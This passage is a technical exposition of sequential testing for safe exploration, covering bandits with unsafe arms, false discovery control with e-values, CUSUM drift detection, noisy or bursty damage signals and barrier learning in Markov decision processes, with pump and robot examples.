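| 0.05 | 0.01 | 99 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 600 | about 300 | 0.2% |

Reducing the slack to a fifth of its value raises exposure more than tenfold, while reducing α to a tenth only about doubles it. A smaller slack also saves some protected arms because it narrows the band in which they are likely to be lost, but the guaranteed share stays at 1 − α.

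The 2020 paper gives the bound 1 − α with each curve of the safety ratio, but the ratio can't exceed about one half at a slack of 0.05 because of the denominator the paper uses.

The charts leave out the in-between arms, which make up most of the acceptable arms that the learner loses. The charts of final values don't give the securing time, although their captions mention longer training. The standard errors describe the average over 16 runs, so they don't show how much a single run may vary. The journal version records the final conservation ratio once the learner has found all the unsafe arms. The experimenters can recognize that moment because they know the true damage probabilities, but a real learner would continue and might discard a few more protected arms.

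### Round-robin, uniform or highest score first

Round-robin and uniform sampling have almost the same average securing time when each arm needs many pulls. Round-robin reaches the certificate sooner because it gives every arm the same number of pulls. Under uniform sampling, the counts differ by chance, and the learner has to wait for the arm with the fewest. For 1,000 arms, the certificate takes about 2.55 million rounds under uniform sampling and 2.38 million under round-robin.

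A learner could also always pull the arm with the highest evidence score. Neither this rule nor round-robin is λ-soft, because each gives all but one arm no chance of being pulled in a given round. The published theorem therefore doesn't cover them, but both still find every unsafe arm. Suppose the learner stopped pulling some unsafe arm under the highest-score rule. That arm's score would stay fixed, while the learner would discard some of the other arms and the scores of the rest would keep falling as it pulled them. Eventually the unsafe arm would have the highest score, and the learner would pull it again.

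In the example with 500 arms barely above the limit and 500 at 5%, the highest-score rule would take roughly 250,000 rounds, about half as many as round-robin. The rule needs to pull a protected arm only until that arm's score is below the lowest score that any unsafe arm reaches before being discarded. The advantage disappears if many arms are close to 7% damage. Their scores hardly fall, so the learner pulls each of them thousands of times before returning to unsafe arms with lower scores.

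The highest-score rule also makes the exposure happen earlier, because it picks the arms that look worst. For a plant that will run for years, the timing hardly matters, since the total exposure is the same. If the pump will make only another 50 runs, the operator would do better to avoid the suspicious settings and never finish the test.

### Choosing arms to answer one question

Sandoval and colleagues test whether at least one arm violates its null hypothesis, and their gambler carries a single sum of money from arm to arm. If all the arms satisfy the null, every bet is fair or unfavourable as long as the gambler picks the arm before seeing the outcome. The probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α under any adaptive sampling rule.

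They also prove that, for the betting methods they consider, the average time to reject is at least log(1/α) divided by the highest growth rate that any single arm allows. Their algorithm, SPRUCE, approaches this limit as α tends to zero, without being given the best arm in advance. It pulls every arm once, then in each round pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its growth rate. The estimate includes a bonus for arms with few pulls, so the algorithm still pulls the other arms from time to time. The growth lost to these pulls increases only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

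For the five pump settings, with bets against a 10% damage rate and α = 0.1, this limit is 15 pulls, all of setting E, which trips in 30% of runs. A round-robin gambler who knew the best stake for every setting would need about 58 rounds, because the money can grow only on D and E. In simulations by Sandoval and colleagues, SPRUCE's growth rate approached that of a gambler who knew the best arm, while the growth rates of round-robin and random selection were only slightly above zero.

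After 15 pulls of E, however, the operator would still know nothing about D. Running the test again on the remaining settings wouldn't certify that they are all safe either, because the test can reject that claim but never confirm it.

### What elimination adds to active testing

In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Elimination in Active Hypothesis Testing*, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examine elimination in a different problem, where exactly one of several hypotheses is true and the learner chooses among measurements to find out which, with an error probability of at most δ. For instance, an engineer might choose which sensor to read to find the one faulty part of a network.

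The elimination method builds on an existing algorithm called Track-and-Stop. In each round, Track-and-Stop takes the most likely hypothesis so far and calculates the mix of measurements that would gather evidence fastest against the rival hypothesis that is hardest to rule out. It then makes the measurement that is furthest behind its share of the mix. With elimination, the learner drops a rival once the evidence against it is strong enough, and recalculates the mix for the remaining rivals.

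Lin and colleagues prove that the average stopping time is at most log(1/δ)/D₀ plus smaller terms, where D₀ is the best achievable rate of evidence against the hardest rival in the full set. Elimination doesn't change the main term. In their bound, it improves only the coefficient of a term that grows like the square root of log(1/δ) × log log(1/δ), so the proven saving becomes small relative to the main term as δ tends to zero.

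The experiments used five hypotheses, five measurements and 1,000 simulated runs per setting. In the "skewed" environment, several rival hypotheses are easy to rule out. In the "hard-weak" environment, the hardest rivals remain for most of the run, and in the "degenerate" environment, some measurements are almost useless. A greedy method chooses whichever measurement best separates the leading hypothesis from its closest rival. The table shows average stopping times for δ = 0.05.

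| Environment | Greedy | Track-and-Stop | Elimination used only for stopping | Elimination also used for sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 768 | 871 | 845 | 727 |
| Hard-weak | 1,094 | 1,108 | 993 | 972 |
| Degenerate | 7,635 | 2,650 | 2,623 | 2,609 |

In the skewed environment, full elimination cuts the stopping time by 16.6%. Lin and colleagues report 19.9% because they divide the saving by the shorter time. Most of this saving comes from the recalculated mix, while in the hard-weak environment most of it comes from stopping earlier. In the skewed environment, the saving falls only from 15% at δ = 0.1 to 13% at δ = 0.001, so the asymptotic result is a poor guide at these error levels.

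The greedy method beats plain Track-and-Stop in the skewed environment but picks the wrong hypothesis in 64% of the degenerate runs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to too many uninformative measurements, but the cause may be more specific. In their table of means, two of the false hypotheses predict identical results for every measurement, which violates the paper's assumption that some measurement can tell any two hypotheses apart. If the greedy method ranks one of these two first, the closest alternative is the other. All measurements then score equally, and the method has no basis for choosing the one that would reveal its mistake. Track-and-Stop avoids this problem because it makes every measurement from time to time, much as a λ-soft learner keeps pulling every arm.

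In the bandit, discarding an arm ends the exposure to that arm and frees its share of the rounds. It doesn't change how many pulls the remaining tests need, because pulling one arm gives no information about another.

The two problems share the trade-off between speed and wrong eliminations. Lin and colleagues multiply the log(1/δ) in their elimination threshold by an "aggressiveness" factor, where 1 is the standard test and smaller values eliminate sooner. In the skewed environment with δ = 0.1, the average stopping time falls from 679 measurements at a factor of 1 to 415 at 0.6, 246 at 0.4 and 74 at 0.2, while the error rate rises from zero to 2.4%, 10.7% and 48.6%. A factor of 0.6 takes 39% fewer measurements than the standard test and still meets the 10% target in this experiment. But the theorem only bounds the error rate by a constant times δ^0.6, and δ^0.6 is already 25%, so a designer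 who needs a guarantee of 10% can't use this factor.

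## Counting errors across many arms

The tolerance α limits the risk to each protected arm separately, so the same α can allow very different numbers of mistakes in a large set.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 arms are unsafe and the other 990 are all at 5% damage, the highest protected rate. With α = 0.05, the learner discards up to 49.5 protected arms on average, along with the 10 unsafe ones, so about 83% of its discards may be mistakes. The conservation ratio is still 95%, because it is calculated from the share of the 990 protected arms that are lost, not the share of discards that are mistakes. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of unsafe arms.

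| Unsafe arms out of 1,000 | Protected arms lost on average, at most | Share of protected arms kept | Share of discards that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 49.5 | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 45 | 95% | 31% |
| 500 | 25 | 95% | 5% |

This is the worst case. If the 990 arms are spread evenly between 0 and 5% damage, the learner loses at most about 6 of them, but 6 would still be more than a third of its discards.

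Mistakes accumulate because a large set of arms almost always contains a few with very unlucky records. *FDR Control with Adaptive Sequential Experimental Design* (Jamieson, 2017) illustrates this with fair coins flipped 100 times each. Ten coins will all land near 50 heads, but among 1,000 Jamieson expects at least one with more than 90. The luckiest would actually get about 66, but the effect is real. Of 990 pump settings that trip in 5% of runs, about three will trip at least 7 times in their first 40 runs, as a setting that trips in nearly 20% of runs typically would.

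### What the designer may want to limit

The conservation ratio is the right target if the arms are roughly interchangeable. A plant with hundreds of similar pump settings loses little if 5% of them are discarded. A tolerance of α for each arm is enough here, however many arms there are, because if each protected arm survives with probability at least 1 − α, the expected share that survives is also at least 1 − α.

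The *family-wise error* is the probability that the learner ever discards any protected arm. A designer should limit this probability if no other arm can replace a lost one, for instance if only one setting can empty a flooded chamber.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of discards that are mistakes, counted as zero if there are no discards. It matters most when every discard leads to further work, such as an engineer taking a valve apart to find the fault. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a drug company that runs an expensive follow-up study on every candidate that looks effective.

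Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, define both error rates for a bandit and require the limits to hold throughout the run. They look for arms whose average is above a known baseline, so their "discoveries" correspond to discards here. Limiting the family-wise error to 5% also limits the false discovery rate to 5%, because the share of discards that are mistaken is zero in any run without a mistake and at most 1 in the others. If every arm is protected, the two rates are equal, because any discard makes that share 1.

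None of these targets limits how many in-between arms the learner discards. If it discards 100 arms at 8% damage along with 10 unsafe ones, all 110 count as correct discards in the false discovery rate. A designer who considers it a mistake to discard the 100 acceptable arms needs one of the tests without slack.

### Dividing the tolerance among the arms

The learner can keep the family-wise error at or below α by giving each of the K arms a tolerance of α/K. The probability of losing at least one protected arm is at most the sum of the probabilities of losing each one, and so at most α. This method, the Bonferroni correction, works even if the arms' outcomes depend on each other.

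The correction lengthens detection only moderately because detection time grows logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks. For an arm at the 10% limit, the corrected bound on the average detection time is 179 pulls at α = 0.05 and 513 at α = 0.05/990. For an arm at 20% damage, the bound rises from 39 pulls to 111. Because the exact number of protected arms isn't known in advance, the learner has to divide α by 1,000 instead of 990, which adds only half a pull at the 10% limit. If the arms were independent, the tolerance per arm could be slightly larger, which would save about one pull at that limit.

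If most of the arms are unsafe, dividing α by K is stricter than necessary. A learner can instead divide α by the number of arms still in the set, which is a sequential form of Holm's method. The first protected arm to be lost would be discarded while all the other protected arms were still in the set, so its tolerance would be at most α divided by the number of protected arms. The tolerances of the protected arms again sum to at most α. With 900 unsafe arms out of 1,000, the bound for an arm at the limit falls from 513 pulls to 402 by the time only one unsafe arm is left.

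Jamieson and Jain first build a set of arms with a controlled false discovery rate, then use its size to estimate how many arms are truly above the baseline. The stricter family-wise test then has to correct only for the remaining arms, with some extra allowance because the estimate is random.

### When the form of the hypotheses removes the correction

A Bonferroni correction has to cover only the null hypotheses that can be true at the same time. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (De Heide, 2026) uses this to explain a puzzle in best-arm identification, where the learner looks for the arm with the highest average reward. Proofs in that field usually divide the permitted error δ among K − 1 arms, but only one statement of the form "arm i is the best" can be true, which suggests that the division is unnecessary.

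The solution depends on which hypothesis is the null. If the null for each arm i is "arm i is not the best", K − 1 of the K nulls are true. Recommending an arm rejects its null, so a wrong recommendation is exactly a family-wise error.

If the null hypothesis for each arm is that it is the best, only one null is true. A learner can test each arm with error probability δ, eliminate the arms it rejects and return the last one left. It is wrong only if it rejects the true null, so it needs no correction across the arms. However, a factor of K − 1 often reappears inside each test. A typical test eliminates an arm as soon as some other arm looks better, which gives the best arm K − 1 chances to lose a comparison by bad luck. De Heide points out that a joint test of all the comparisons might avoid this, so the factor isn't inherent to the problem.

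All K arms could be protected at once, so a safety learner must correct for all K to control the family-wise error rate, unless it has other information. Suppose the operator knows that exactly one of 1,000 settings is protected. Then only one of the 1,000 null hypotheses can be true, so the learner can test every arm at α = 0.05, and the detection bound falls from 513 pulls to 179. If at most 100 settings can be protected, dividing α by 100 is enough, and the bound is 402 pulls. The tests themselves need no further correction, because each compares an arm with a fixed damage rate, not with the other arms.

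The same reasoning improves the good-arm method of Cho and colleagues, which corrects for two tests on each arm. Exactly one of the two nulls is true for each arm, so correcting for K tests instead of 2K is enough. In their four-arm simulation, this would reduce the asymptotic prediction of the number of pulls from 2,531 to 2,185.

De Heide also notes that for a fixed number of arms, the correction becomes negligible relative to log(1/δ) as δ tends to zero. With 1,000 arms and a tolerance of 0.05, however, the correction is large, adding 6.9 to a threshold that would otherwise be 3.0.

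### A threshold that falls as more arms look unsafe

Limiting the false discovery rate is easier when there are many unsafe arms, because one mistake is a smaller share of 100 discards than of two. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, therefore allows a higher p-value threshold when it rejects more hypotheses. It sorts the p-values of K hypotheses from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/K, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. If all the nulls were true, about K × αk/K = αk p-values would fall below that threshold by chance, a share α of the k rejections.

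Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapt the procedure to *e-values*, which are nonnegative measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the null. The gambler's money L, from the proof of the discard rule, is an e-value for a protected arm. Their *e-BH* procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the arms by the gambler's money, from most to least.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th arm in this order has at least K/(αk) units.
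3. Discard the first k arms. If no k qualifies, discard none.

A single suspicious arm needs K/α units, as with the Bonferroni correction. If there are two suspicious arms, each needs half as much, and if there are ten, each needs a tenth. If all K arms look unsafe, the requirement falls to 1/α, the threshold of the ordinary discard rule.

For the five pump settings and α = 0.1, the requirement is 50/k units. Suppose the controller first applies the procedure after running each setting 35 times.

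| Place k | Setting | Trips in 35 runs | Gambler's money | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 9 | 125.5 | 50 |
| 2 | D | 7 | 28.2 | 25 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 1.42 | 16.7 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 0.67 | 12.5 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0.32 | 10 |

The largest k that qualifies is 2, so the controller discards E and D. With a Bonferroni correction, it would discard only E, because D has fewer than 50 units.

The decision about D depends on E's record. If E had tripped seven times, both settings would have 28.2 units. The controller could not discard either one alone, but it would discard both because each meets the requirement of 25 for discarding two together. If E had tripped six times, it would have 13.3 units and the controller would keep both. D's record is the same in all three cases, which may be awkward for an engineer who has to explain why the controller discarded a setting.

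The proof that e-BH works is short. Let R be the number of discards. Each discarded arm has at least K/(αR) units, so 1/R is at most αL/K for that arm. Each mistaken discard adds 1/R to the share of mistakes. The share is therefore at most the sum of αL/K over all the protected arms, discarded or not. L averages at most 1 for each of them, so

false discovery rate ≤ α × (number of protected arms)/K.

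The proof doesn't assume the arms are independent, because averages add however the arms are related. In the pump example, only A and B are protected, so the limit is 4% instead of the nominal 10%. The requirement never falls below 1/α, so each protected arm and the conservation ratio also keep their individual guarantees.

The next table compares the targets for 1,000 arms, with 10 unsafe arms at the limit and 990 protected arms at 5% damage. Each target is set to 5%.

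| Target | Units needed for a discard | Average pulls to reach them at the limit, at most | Protected arms lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation ratio | 20 | 179 | up to 49.5 |
| False discovery rate (e-BH) | 20,000 for one arm, 2,000 for ten together | 513 and 402 | about 0.5 or fewer |
| Family-wise error | 20,000 | 513 | up to 0.05 |

With so few unsafe arms, e-BH saves at most about a fifth of the pulls compared with family-wise control, so a designer might as well use family-wise control, which gives the stronger guarantee. The saving grows with the number of unsafe arms. With 100 unsafe arms, the requirement can fall to 200 units, which takes at most 290 pulls on average. With 500, it can fall to 40 units, which takes at most 212 pulls on average.

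*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below the target, which reduces detection power. In the pump example, the size of this gap depends on where the protected arms lie. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 5% damage instead of all being at 5%, a requirement of 2,000 units would discard only about 0.03 protected arms on average, and the false discovery rate would be roughly 0.3%.

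### Repeating the procedure after every pull

Xu and colleagues rerun e-BH on a bandit's evidence after every round. They separate the rule that chooses arms from the rule that declares discoveries, and prove that the false discovery rate stays below its limit for any sampling rule and any stopping time. The evidence must be an e-process, such as the gambler's money.

Ordinary p-values don't have this advantage. When a learner picks arms based on earlier results, the arms' p-values depend on each other even if their outcomes are independent. The guarantee for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then weakens from α to α(1 + log(1/α)), or from 5% to 20%. To get back to 5%, the learner would have to run the procedure at about 0.87%, which would add about 85 pulls to the detection time of an arm at the limit. If the outcomes can depend on each other in any way, the guarantee worsens by a factor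 of about log K.

Jamieson and Jain, who used p-values, proved their result with an even larger correction, which divides a level of 0.05 by 42. They suspected that the correction came mostly from their proof and advised leaving it out in practice. But p-values need some extra condition in general. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) constructs two p-values that are independent at every fixed time and individually valid at any stopping time. A stopping rule that depends on both still raises the false discovery rate of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure above α. The pump controller avoids this problem if it uses 1/L as its p-value, because Benjamini-Hochberg then discards the same arms as e-BH.

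e-BH has a condition of its own. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that the evidence about each arm must remain valid for someone who sees the data from all the arms. This is automatic if the arms are independent. Suppose instead that setting A's trips reveal whether B will trip on its next run. An operator could stop at once if B's next run will be clean, and otherwise let it trip and double the gambler's money. If B trips in 5% of runs, the gambler ends with 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05 units on average, so L is no longer an e-value. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if each round's outcomes depend on the past only through conditions that the learner observes in that round. The outcomes within a round may still depend on each other.

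Another difficulty is that e-BH can take back a rejection. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows how further data on one hypothesis can cancel the rejection of another. A safety learner avoids this by never pulling a discarded arm again. The gambler's money for each discarded arm then stays fixed, so the discarded arms continue to meet the requirement together, and the set of discards can only grow. The false discovery guarantee still holds, because each fixed amount is the gambler's money at a stopping time and still averages at most 1.

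However, the learner must not credit the arms still in use with the highest amount they have reached. With dependent arms, Tavyrikov and colleagues found a two-arm example where this raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08α. One remedy is to replace the highest amount with its square root minus 1, which is a valid e-process. An arm would then have to reach 441 units to count as having 20, so freezing the discarded arms requires much smaller amounts.

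### The price in rounds

Jamieson and Jain also compare the total number of rounds each target takes. Each target combines a limit on mistakes with one of two detection requirements: finding most of the arms above the baseline on average, or finding all of them with high probability. For 1,000 arms with 10 above the baseline, their formulas give the following relative numbers of rounds. The formulas leave out constants and very slowly growing factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

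| | Find most of the 10 arms | Find all 10 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the false discovery rate | 1,000 | 2,290 |
| Limit the family-wise error | 1,059 | 2,349 |

Controlling mistakes more strictly hardly changes the total number of pulls, because it requires extra pulls only of the 10 arms the learner is trying to find. Finding all 10 more than doubles the total, because one of them may look harmless at first by chance, so the learner has to keep pulling the other 990 arms long enough to tell the difference.

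Family-wise control nearly triples the exposure bound for 10 unsafe arms, from about 1,790 pulls to 5,130. The extra pulls of protected arms add nothing to exposure.

In their simulations, Jamieson and Jain always pulled the undeclared arm whose average could plausibly be highest, which is similar to the highest-score rule. This took at most about a third of the samples needed when pulling all the undeclared arms evenly.

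## When damage drifts, is mislabelled or arrives late

The tests so far assume that an arm's damage probability never changes, that its pulls are independent, that the damage signal is correct and that damage appears immediately. All four assumptions can be false for a real pump.

### Drift and the CUSUM score

The betting proof of the discard rule shows that drift within the protected range does no harm. The problem is an arm that becomes unsafe after a long good record.

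Suppose setting A makes 1,000 runs with a trip probability of 2%. Its evidence score falls by 0.039 per pull on average, to about −39. A bearing then wears out and the trip probability jumps to 20%. The score now rises by 0.095 per pull, but because it starts from −39 instead of zero, it takes about 437 pulls on average to reach the threshold, compared with 27 for an arm that was at 20% from the start. The pump trips about 87 times in the meantime. Each further 100 pulls at 2% would add another 41 pulls to the delay. An engineer could notice the higher trip rate or the rising score earlier, but the rule doesn't discard the setting until the score reaches the threshold.

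The usual repair is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) credits to Page (1954). It resets a negative score to zero before each pull:

new score = max(old score, 0) + gain from this pull.

Setting A's CUSUM score is close to zero when the bearing wears out, however long the setting has run well. From then on, the score is never below that of a fresh test started at the change. The average delay is therefore at most 31 pulls, the corrected bound for an arm at 20%.

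Any rule that keeps resetting the score eventually discards every protected arm with a nonzero damage probability. No α below 1 can bound the probability of this happening, so the usual measure is the mean time to a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that with a threshold of log(1/α), this mean is at least 1/α pulls.

The proof uses a crowd of gamblers. A new gambler with 1 unit joins at every pull and bets against the arm from then on. If the arm is protected, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the crowd's total is on average at most the number of pulls so far. The CUSUM score tracks the richest gambler's wealth. When that gambler reaches 1/α units, the crowd holds at least as much, so the average number of pulls by then is at least 1/α.

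For α = 0.1, this guarantees a mean of only ten pulls before a false discard. The actual mean is about 570 pulls for an arm at 5% damage and about 23,000 for one at 2%. If the controller ran each setting ten times a day, it would still wrongly discard setting B after about two months on average. Raising the threshold to 1,000 units (α = 0.001) extends the mean for setting B to roughly 70,000 pulls, or 19 years. The average delay in discarding an arm that moves to 20% damage is then at most 80 pulls.

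Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, posed the problem of minimising the worst-case detection delay for a given mean time to a false alarm. He showed that CUSUM solves it asymptotically, as that mean time grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes how his proof uses one-sided tests, the same kind as the discard rule, to assess change detectors. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, even a method that knew the damage rates before and after the change would need about log(1/α)/D observations, where D is the divergence between the two rates.

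A safe arm can be lost well before the mean time to a false alarm. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) warns that the mean fully describes the risk only if the times to a false alarm are roughly geometric, meaning that the risk per pull is about constant. This is nearly true for CUSUM with independent pulls, because each return to zero restarts the test. An arm at 5% with a mean of 570 pulls therefore has a roughly 10% chance of being lost within its first hundred pulls. For a plant with a limited life, a limit on the chance of a false alarm within m pulls is more useful. A threshold of A units keeps that chance at or below m/A, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) recounts. If each setting will make at most 1,000 runs, a threshold of 10,000 units limits the chance of losing a protected setting to 10%. The average delay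 in detecting a change to 20% is then at most 104 pulls.

A learner can also keep a lifetime tolerance of α. The gamblers then share a single unit between them, and later gamblers start with less. Their total money satisfies Ville's inequality, so it reaches 1/α for a protected arm with probability at most α. The learner still stores one number per arm:

new total = (old total + next gambler's share) × this pull's likelihood-ratio factor.

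Saha and Ramdas suggest making the n-th share proportional to 1/(n(1 + log n)²), which shrinks slowly. The gambler who joins at pull 1,001 starts with about 0.0000094 units and must reach 10. The next table compares the methods when an arm's damage rises from 2% to 20%.

| Score | False discards of a protected arm | Average delay after 1,000 good pulls | After 100,000 good pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
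| Original test, α = 0.1 | probability at most 10% | about 437 pulls | about 41,000 |
| CUSUM, threshold 10 units | mean time at least 10 pulls | at most 31 | at most 31 |
| CUSUM, threshold 1,000 units | mean time at least 1,000 pulls | at most 80 | at most 80 |
| Shared unit, α = 0.1 | probability at most 10% | at most 153 | at most 211 |

The shared unit is the better choice if discards are permanent, because a learner using CUSUM would eventually discard almost every arm. CUSUM suits a plant where an alarm leads to an inspection and the engineer can put a sound setting back into use. None of these scores can detect that a discarded arm has improved, because the learner no longer pulls it.

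### Wrong labels

Suppose the relay sensor reports a trip in 5% of the runs in which nothing happened. A setting that really trips in 3% of runs then appears to trip in

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 7.85%

of them. This is above the break-even rate of 7.24%, so the learner is certain to discard the setting, after 502 to 653 pulls on average. The same happens to every setting with a true rate above 2.4%. Even a setting that never trips appears to be at 5%, right at the edge of the protected range.

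An engineer can't identify the sensor's errors from the damage signals alone, because a perfect sensor on a setting with a true trip rate of 7.85% would produce the same record. One warning sign is that no setting appears to trip in less than about 5% of runs. To measure the error, the engineer has to check some of the reported trips by hand or run the sensor while the pump is in a condition known to be harmless.

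If the sensor has a known false-alarm rate f and misses a known share m of real trips, an arm with true damage probability p appears to have

p′ = f + p(1 − m − f).

The repair applies this formula to both tested rates and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. With f = 0.05 and m = 0, the limit moves from 0.10 to 0.145 and the edge of the protected range from 0.05 to 0.0975. A reported trip now adds 0.397 to the score instead of 0.693, while a clean run still subtracts 0.054. The full guarantee again covers the setting at 3%. However, the average detection time rises from 111–145 pulls to 203–238 at the limit, and from 24–31 to 43–50 for setting D.

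Missed damage has the opposite effect. If the sensor misses half the trips, a setting that trips on 12% of runs appears to trip on 6%. The learner then has at least a 70% chance of keeping this unsafe setting forever, and it may keep any setting with a true rate below 14.5%. Correcting for the misses with the formula halves the tested rates to 0.05 and 0.025. A reported trip again adds 0.693, but a clean run subtracts only 0.026, because it may hide a trip. Detecting a setting at the limit takes 231 to 300 pulls on average.

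The correction is sensitive to errors in f. Suppose the engineer knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 3% and 7%, and that the sensor misses nothing. A protected arm at 5% may appear to be as high as 11.65%, and an unsafe arm at 10% as low as 12.7%. To keep both guarantees, the test has to tell these two rates apart, which takes about 4,400 to 4,600 pulls at the limit. If the uncertainty were more than about 2.6 percentage points either way, the ranges would overlap and no test could keep both guarantees with this slack. Using a few hundred runs to calibrate the sensor would save thousands of pulls for each arm near the limit.

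The formula also assumes that the sensor errs at random and at the same rate for every setting. For errors that don't fit this assumption, Shin and colleagues point to tests for heavy-tailed data in which an adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the observations. These tests require a limit on how many errors there are, but no model of the errors.

### Bursts of damage

Suppose trips come in bursts. A setting trips in 5% of runs overall, but after a trip the relay stays warm and the next run trips with probability 50%. After a clean run, the probability is 2.6%. The overall rate is protected, but the probability of falsely discarding the setting is between 29% and 37% instead of at most 10%.

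The gambler benefits from the bursts. After a trip, the average factor for the next bet is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.947, or 1.47, so that bet increases the gambler's money by almost half on average. The bets after clean runs are slightly unfavourable, but bursts make four trips in quick succession much more likely, and four are enough for a discard. An engineer can check an arm for this problem by comparing its trip rate right after a trip with its overall rate.

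The betting proof assumes that the damage probability, given everything so far, never exceeds μ − ε, and the bursty arm breaks this condition. CUSUM's guarantee on the mean time to a false alarm requires the same condition, but not independence. Shin and colleagues illustrate the condition with the win record of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. Their null hypothesis allows the team's chance of winning to vary with form and injuries, as long as it never exceeds 49% given the past games. They also run a detector on the team's points differences, with a mean time to a false alarm of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. It signals an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

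The corrected bound on the average detection time and the exponential bound on survival both hold without independence if an unsafe arm's damage probability, given the past, is at least μ at every pull. This is because the arm's score still gains at least kl(μ, μ − ε) per pull on average. A bursty arm that is unsafe only on average may take longer to detect, but the learner still discards it eventually.

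One fix is to skip the bet on any run that follows a trip. The gambler decides this before seeing the outcome, so the proof still holds, and the setting in the example is protected because its trip probability after a clean run is 2.6%. But the test then measures only how often bursts begin, not how long they last. A setting whose bursts begin after 4% of clean runs and last ten runs on average trips in 29% of all runs, yet it would still count as protected under this test. The plant would need a second test for the length of bursts, or a model that covers both. Saha and Ramdas construct change detectors for such a model, a two-state Markov chain in which the chance of damage depends on whether the previous pull caused damage.

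An arm's risk of causing damage can depend on earlier pulls of other arms. If setting E overheats the pump, the pump may be more likely to trip on the next run under setting B, and the learner will count that trip against B. Adjusting the score can't correct this, because the test attributes the damage to the wrong arm.

### Damage that arrives late

To assign blame correctly, the learner must account for the condition in which an action leaves the system. Castellano and colleagues do this in the journal version with a Markov decision process. The system is in one of a finite number of states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and of damage. The goal is stricter than in the bandit because the learner must find behaviour that avoids damage with probability one.

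They give each pair of a state s and an action a a barrier value B(s, a), which is either 0 or minus infinity. In the true barrier function, minus infinity means that after taking this action in this state, no later choice of actions can reduce the probability of damage to zero. The learner starts with zeros everywhere. After taking action a in state s, it observes the next state s′ and the damage signal d, and updates

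B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The term log(1 − d) is 0 for a clean step and minus infinity for damage. The learner therefore rules out a pair if it causes damage at once, or if it leads to a state in which the learner has already ruled out every action. A pair that it has ruled out never returns.

The learner works backwards from damage, ruling out unsafe actions one step at a time. In one example, a pump is cool, warm or hot and can run slow or fast. A hot pump trips with probability 0.2 at either speed. Running a warm pump fast makes it hot with probability 0.3, and running it slow cools it. The learner first sees the hot pump trip at each speed and rules out both speeds in that state. The next time a fast run turns the warm pump hot, the learner also rules out running a warm pump fast, although that run did not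 trip.

Castellano and colleagues bound the average number of samples before the learner has found every unsafe pair by

(L + 1) |S||A|/ρ × log(|S||A| + 1).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The lag L is the largest number of steps the damage from an unsafe pair may take to show. The same expression bounds the average exposure, the number of samples spent on unsafe pairs. For the three-state pump, L is 1 and ρ is 0.2, so the bound is 117 samples, while direct calculation gives 53.

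The theorem defines ρ only by the probabilities of moving between states, but ρ must also be a lower bound on the nonzero damage probabilities. A machine with one state and one action, which trips once in 100 runs, has a transition probability of 1, yet the learner needs 100 samples on average to find the danger. The proof also assumes that the learner can sample any state-action pair at will, but a real pump has to run until it is hot before anyone can test how it behaves when hot.

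The bound grows almost in proportion to the number of pairs. Castellano and colleagues contrast this with learning a nearly optimal policy, where the known sample requirements include a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³ and γ is the weight given to future rewards. At γ = 0.99, that factor is a million. The barrier learner avoids it because it only has to observe that something can happen, without estimating how often. But 1/ρ can be just as large if some dangerous transition is very rare.

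### The robot experiment

Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moves at 0.5 m/s through a 5 × 5 square with an obstacle in the middle. Hitting the obstacle or an outer wall counts as damage. They divided the robot's position, heading and choice of new heading into a grid of 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot first learned the barrier over two million episodes, each starting at a random point and ending after 100 steps or at the first collision.

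In a second task, two robots had to travel from one corner of the square to a target in another. Both used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, but one could choose only actions that the barrier allowed. After 20,000 training episodes, all 100 test runs with the barrier reached the target safely, compared with 49 of 100 without it, and the results were the same after 50,000 episodes. The robot with the barrier usually needed fewer steps, even though it kept further away from the obstacle. The coarse grid may explain the extra distance, because an action that causes even one collision from anywhere in a grid cell is ruled out for the whole cell.

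The comparison leaves out the episodes used to learn the barrier, which were 40 times as many as in the longer training run. Many of them ended in collisions, since only a collision reveals immediate danger. The experiment shows that a robot can reuse a barrier for a new task, but not that learning the barrier and the task together takes less time or causes less damage than Q-learning alone. If the walls stay in place and the tasks change often, learning the barrier may be worth the initial episodes and collisions.

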